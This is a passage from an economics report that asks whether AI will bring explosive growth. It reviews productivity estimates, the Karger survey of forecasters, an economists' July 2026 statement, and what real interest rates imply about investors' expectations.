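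These calculations add and subtract items in the accounts, so they don't show what the economy would have been like without the boom. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this with the model that the Federal Reserve uses. In the simulation, data-centre building has raised GDP by about 0.3% in total. Including the rise in share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more, brings the effect to about 0.6%. The effect is small partly because the economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates and people build fewer houses. Furman warns that this is only one model. Competition for workers may also be reducing other kinds of building, since The National Memo reports that construction other than data centres has been shrinking since the start of 2025.

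None of this shows that AI makes anyone more productive, because a data centre adds the same amount to GDP during construction whether its chips later do useful work or sit idle. The effect can also reverse, and Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth.

### Revenue, tokens and GDP

AI use can raise output only if customers find AI worth paying for. Capital Economics calculates that the current pace of investment would require major AI companies to earn about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which its chief North America economist thinks is very unlikely.

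That sum would be a little under 2% of today's world GDP. If AI had that cost share and its price at fixed quality fell tenfold a year, Hulten's theorem implies it would add about 4 percentage points to annual world growth. So even if AI earned revenue that sceptics consider out of reach, growth would stay far below 30% unless AI's share kept rising.

Token volumes are a poor proxy for revenue, because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew nearly 70-fold between December 2024 and March 2026, while the US economy grew by less than 3%. Spending on AI has risen as its price has fallen, although Demirer and colleagues' findings suggest that the lower price explains little of the rise.

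### What people and firms do with AI

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of US workers used generative AI by August 2025. Firms have been slower to adopt AI, and the Productivity Institute describes their adoption in late 2025 as limited but rising, mostly among large firms. According to figures in Cunningham's list, about 75% of large firms in the euro area use AI, but fewer than 25% of employees use it regularly.

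People who use AI often become much more productive. Cunningham cites customer-service staff whose productivity rose by 14% in the first month with an AI assistant and settled at about 25% after three months. Controlled experiments with translators and consultants also found large gains. These people were doing tasks that suit AI, so we can't apply the results to the whole economy without knowing how much work AI affects.

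Korinek and colleagues' starting figures for mid-2026 make a rough calculation possible. People used AI for about 1.4% of all human work and saved 26% to 36% of the cost where they did. Labour is about 60% of total costs, so the gain is

0.014 × (0.26 to 0.36) × 0.6 = 0.2% to 0.3%

of GDP. If it built up evenly over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, AI added 0.06 to 0.09 points a year. That is close to Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07, and it fits Furman's view that signs of higher productivity exist but are small and debatable. But savings on a task become extra output only if people use the freed time productively.

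### Small effects or late ones

One reading of these numbers is that AI has a small effect on output because it produces only modest savings on a limited set of tasks. On this reading, wider adoption will add a little more, and then the gains will level off.

The other reading is that the gains come late. Goldman Sachs's 2023 study of earlier technologies, also in Cunningham's list, found that productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted it. Electricity took about 30 years. The gains were delayed because firms had to reorganise first. If AI drafts contracts in minutes but every contract still waits two weeks for a manager's signature, the firm sells no more than before. Reorganising also takes staff time, which counts as a cost immediately, while the new way of working doesn't count as output, so measured productivity can dip before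 it rises.

The speed of adoption is evidence against the simplest version of this second reading, that the gains are late because too few workers use AI. The Penn Wharton forecast assumed that 40–50% of workers would use AI by the end of its first decade, and 37% were already using it less than three years after ChatGPT's release. If the gains are late, the larger cause is that AI has changed little of each user's work.

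Better data could show whether the need to reorganise is delaying AI's effects or the effects are just small. If reorganisation is the bottleneck, firms that adopted AI early should pull further ahead of similar firms each year, especially if they redesigned jobs around it. If the effects are small, a gap should open within months and then stay constant. The customer-service gains levelled off after three months, but they reflect individuals learning to use a tool, not a company changing. Simply comparing adopters with other firms would mislead, because well-run firms tend to adopt first. Researchers would need data from firms that introduced AI in different offices at different times, preferably chosen at random.

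Nordhaus's test for hidden gains could be repeated for AI. If AI's gains are late rather than small, productivity growth should pick up in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and law, before it does in construction. A pickup confined to chipmakers and software companies would fit better with small gains.

### Whether an acceleration would be visible yet

Productivity growth varies from year to year. Suppose it typically differs from its trend by 1 percentage point. The average over n years is then uncertain by about 1/√n points. If an increase of x points counts as detectable once it is twice that uncertainty, detecting it takes 4/x² years. An effect of 0.7 points, roughly Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, would take about eight years to detect. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would take about 800, which is too long to confirm it from national statistics alone. An effect of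 3 points would be detectable within a year.

The extrapolation could therefore be correct without showing up in today's data. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year, it would still add less than 1 point in 2029, but total growth would pass 30% in 2035. Until about 2030, this path would look much like one on which AI never added more than half a point.

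Nordhaus's tests check whether capital is gradually replacing labour across the economy, so they could also miss a feedback loop inside AI research, which could run for some time before it changed GDP or income shares. Finding that capital and labour are complements (σ < 1) would not rule out explosive growth either. In *Data-Driven Automation*, output can become infinite at a finite date even though the two are complements at any moment, because machines that learn from data eventually do every task well enough to replace people.

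The fastest forecasts are the easiest to check. Anthropic's extreme scenario implies about 8 extra percentage points of growth a year on average up to 2030, so if US growth is still near 2% in 2028, that scenario will have failed. The same result would be very weak evidence for or against Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, in which growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

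## What do forecasters and financial markets expect?

Most economists who have estimated AI's effects expect US growth to stay near its usual rate, even if AI becomes far more capable. Some AI researchers expect much faster growth. Interest rates also reflect investors' expectations, because the rates investors accept depend on how rich they expect to be.

### A survey of four groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

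Each respondent gave a probability for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

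An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of today's human workers. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario happens.

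| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the highest median, 5.3%, is less than a fifth of the 30% that would count as explosive. A minority of the AI specialists forecast growth well above 10% in the rapid scenario.

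The economists' forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario imply a US economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecasts do. That is a small gain for AI that can do most physical and office work. In *GATE*, growth becomes explosive well before AI can do every task. But the scenarios describe what AI could do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use.

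Slow adoption was also the economists' most common reason for modest forecasts. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their other reasons included an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption explains low growth before 2030 better than it explains 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 to 20 years to reorganise around AI.

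### Disagreement about the same AI

Economists' forecasts differ partly because they disagree about how good AI will get, and partly because they disagree about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues measured both by breaking down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about which AI scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16%. The other 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty.

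The 0.3% is so small because most economists think that even rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%, a difference that changes a growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. When all of them assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

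The result depends on who took part. For someone who thinks rapid AI would bring 30% growth, the same change in probability would raise expected growth by almost 4 points, so disagreement about AI would matter a great deal among people who hold that view. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, had concluded from published forecasts in 2025, which covered a wider range of opinion, that the dispute was mainly about AI.

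Respondents could also have imagined different kinds of AI when they assumed rapid progress. Those who departed from the scenario usually expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This difference matters because physical work is one of the main bottlenecks in growth models. Karger and colleagues also suspect that displaying past growth rates prominently on the survey page may have drawn forecasts towards them. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

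A separate panel in February 2026 somewhat supports the finding. Its members thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the survey's respondents did, but they made almost the same economic forecasts.

### Much faster growth, or a longer wait

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data and trends, Yafah Edelman, extended the computing trends as far as they were willing to. They expected the largest training runs in 2030 to use about a thousand times as much computing as those in 2025. They projected that economic growth would reach 10% a year by 2035, and one of them said the forecast "goes bananas" by 2040. They joked that economists would find the 10% figure insanely high and AI researchers would find it insanely low.

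Sevilla and Edelman disagree with the surveyed economists mainly about adoption. They think AI spreads unusually fast because people already have it on their phones, a developer can add a new ability to an existing app overnight, and AI can help firms connect it to their work. They expect delays to come mostly from building data centres and training models.

Their economic argument is looser than their computing forecast. They reasoned that if AI companies doubled their revenue every year, reaching several hundred billion dollars by 2030, economic growth would double. In a $30 trillion economy, doubling a 2% growth rate requires an extra $600 billion of output each year. If AI revenue rose from $250 billion to $500 billion, the increase would cover less than half of that even if every customer were American. The rest would have to come from investment, or from customers gaining more than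 they pay.

One of the two people on the podcast said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI in November 2026. This supports their view of how fast AI is improving, but the growth forecast also depends on firms using AI.

Other researchers have expected the AI itself to take much longer to arrive. Karger and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of 2,778 AI researchers was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. The respondents answered before the first reasoning models appeared, so many may now expect an earlier date.

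### The economists' statement

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) contains the full text of the economists' statement. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They see risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and steer AI towards complementing people.

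The statement contains no growth rate, probability or specific policy, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. Korinek and Acemoglu both did, despite their dispute over which tasks AI can learn. The signatures show wide agreement that a transformation is possible and worth preparing for, but they are not evidence that economists expect explosive growth.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". Acemoglu defended the statement, arguing that the current focus on artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work, so AI needs a new direction.

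### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They would rather borrow and spend now. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to test what investors believe about AI. If investors expected AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone, lenders would demand higher real (after-inflation) interest rates.

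A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γ × g + d

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and d is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and d is zero, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 2% for 15 years and 30% for the next 15, the 30-year real rate would be about 16%.

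Actual rates are far lower. The US government sells bonds whose repayments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. On 23 November 2026, five-year bonds of this kind yielded 2.58%, ten-year bonds 2.78% and thirty-year bonds 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. These yields are close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, they concluded from low long-term interest rates that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

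There is also room for a moderate probability of explosive growth. Suppose investors think there is a chance p that, by the time a bond matures, people will be either dead or so rich that its repayment hardly matters to them. They then value the bond at a fraction p less than they otherwise would. For a bond that matures in T years, this raises the yearly yield by

−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
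|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A 30-year yield of 3.19% is therefore strong evidence that investors do not think explosive growth by the 2050s is nearly certain. It is only weak evidence against their giving it a 10% or even a 25% chance, because nobody knows to within a percentage point what the yield would be without AI.

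### Why real yields have risen

The ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November, and *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that an auction that month produced the highest ten-year real yield since 2002. If AI explained the whole rise, the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years would be about 10%, according to the table.

AI probably explains only a small part of the recent rise in long-term yields. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think inflation and government deficits matter more. A fifth of a one-point rise is 0.2 points, which would fit either a 2% chance of explosive growth or extinction, or certainty that growth will be 0.2 points a year faster. Yields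 alone therefore don't show whether investors expect a small chance of explosive growth or a modest increase.

Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports a similar view from JPMorgan Private Bank, that investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom. But AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting faster growth, because AI companies are selling large amounts of bonds to pay for data centres and competing with governments for the same savings. Seamus Mac Gorain, head of global rates at JPMorgan's asset-management arm, expects this borrowing to ease only after 2027, according to HeadTopics' *JPMorgan Analyst Predicts Bond Yields Stuck High Until AI Debt Surge Ends*.

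Policy also affects yields: when the US Treasury announced in August that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds, 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). By the formula, the same fall would require investors to cut their estimate of the chance of explosive growth or extinction by almost 3 percentage points. Ten-year real yields reached 4.41% in January 2000, well above today's level, but the growth that investors hoped for from the internet did not last.

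### Objections to the test

Faster growth might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero because people who expect to lose their wages have a strong reason to save. The extra return that shares have to offer over safe assets rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20, so bond yields would be a poor guide to expected growth.

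Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, they would have little reason to save for it. But if AI made it possible to buy an extra 20 years of healthy life, money would be worth more later, and people might save more now.

Interest rates also reflect the beliefs of wealthy investors, few of whom seem to expect explosive growth. Someone who does expect it can bet on rising rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back after their price falls. But the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds. If they do so only after growth has taken off, the person who made the bet will already be rich when the profit comes, and so has little reason to bet enough to move the market.

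If investors think like the economists in the Karger survey, AI should hardly affect real interest rates. A 14% chance of rapid AI progress that would add one percentage point to growth raises expected growth by 0.14 points, and the real interest rate by about as much. Current yields are consistent with such a small effect, so they are independent evidence against explosive growth only if investors know something about AI that the economists do not.
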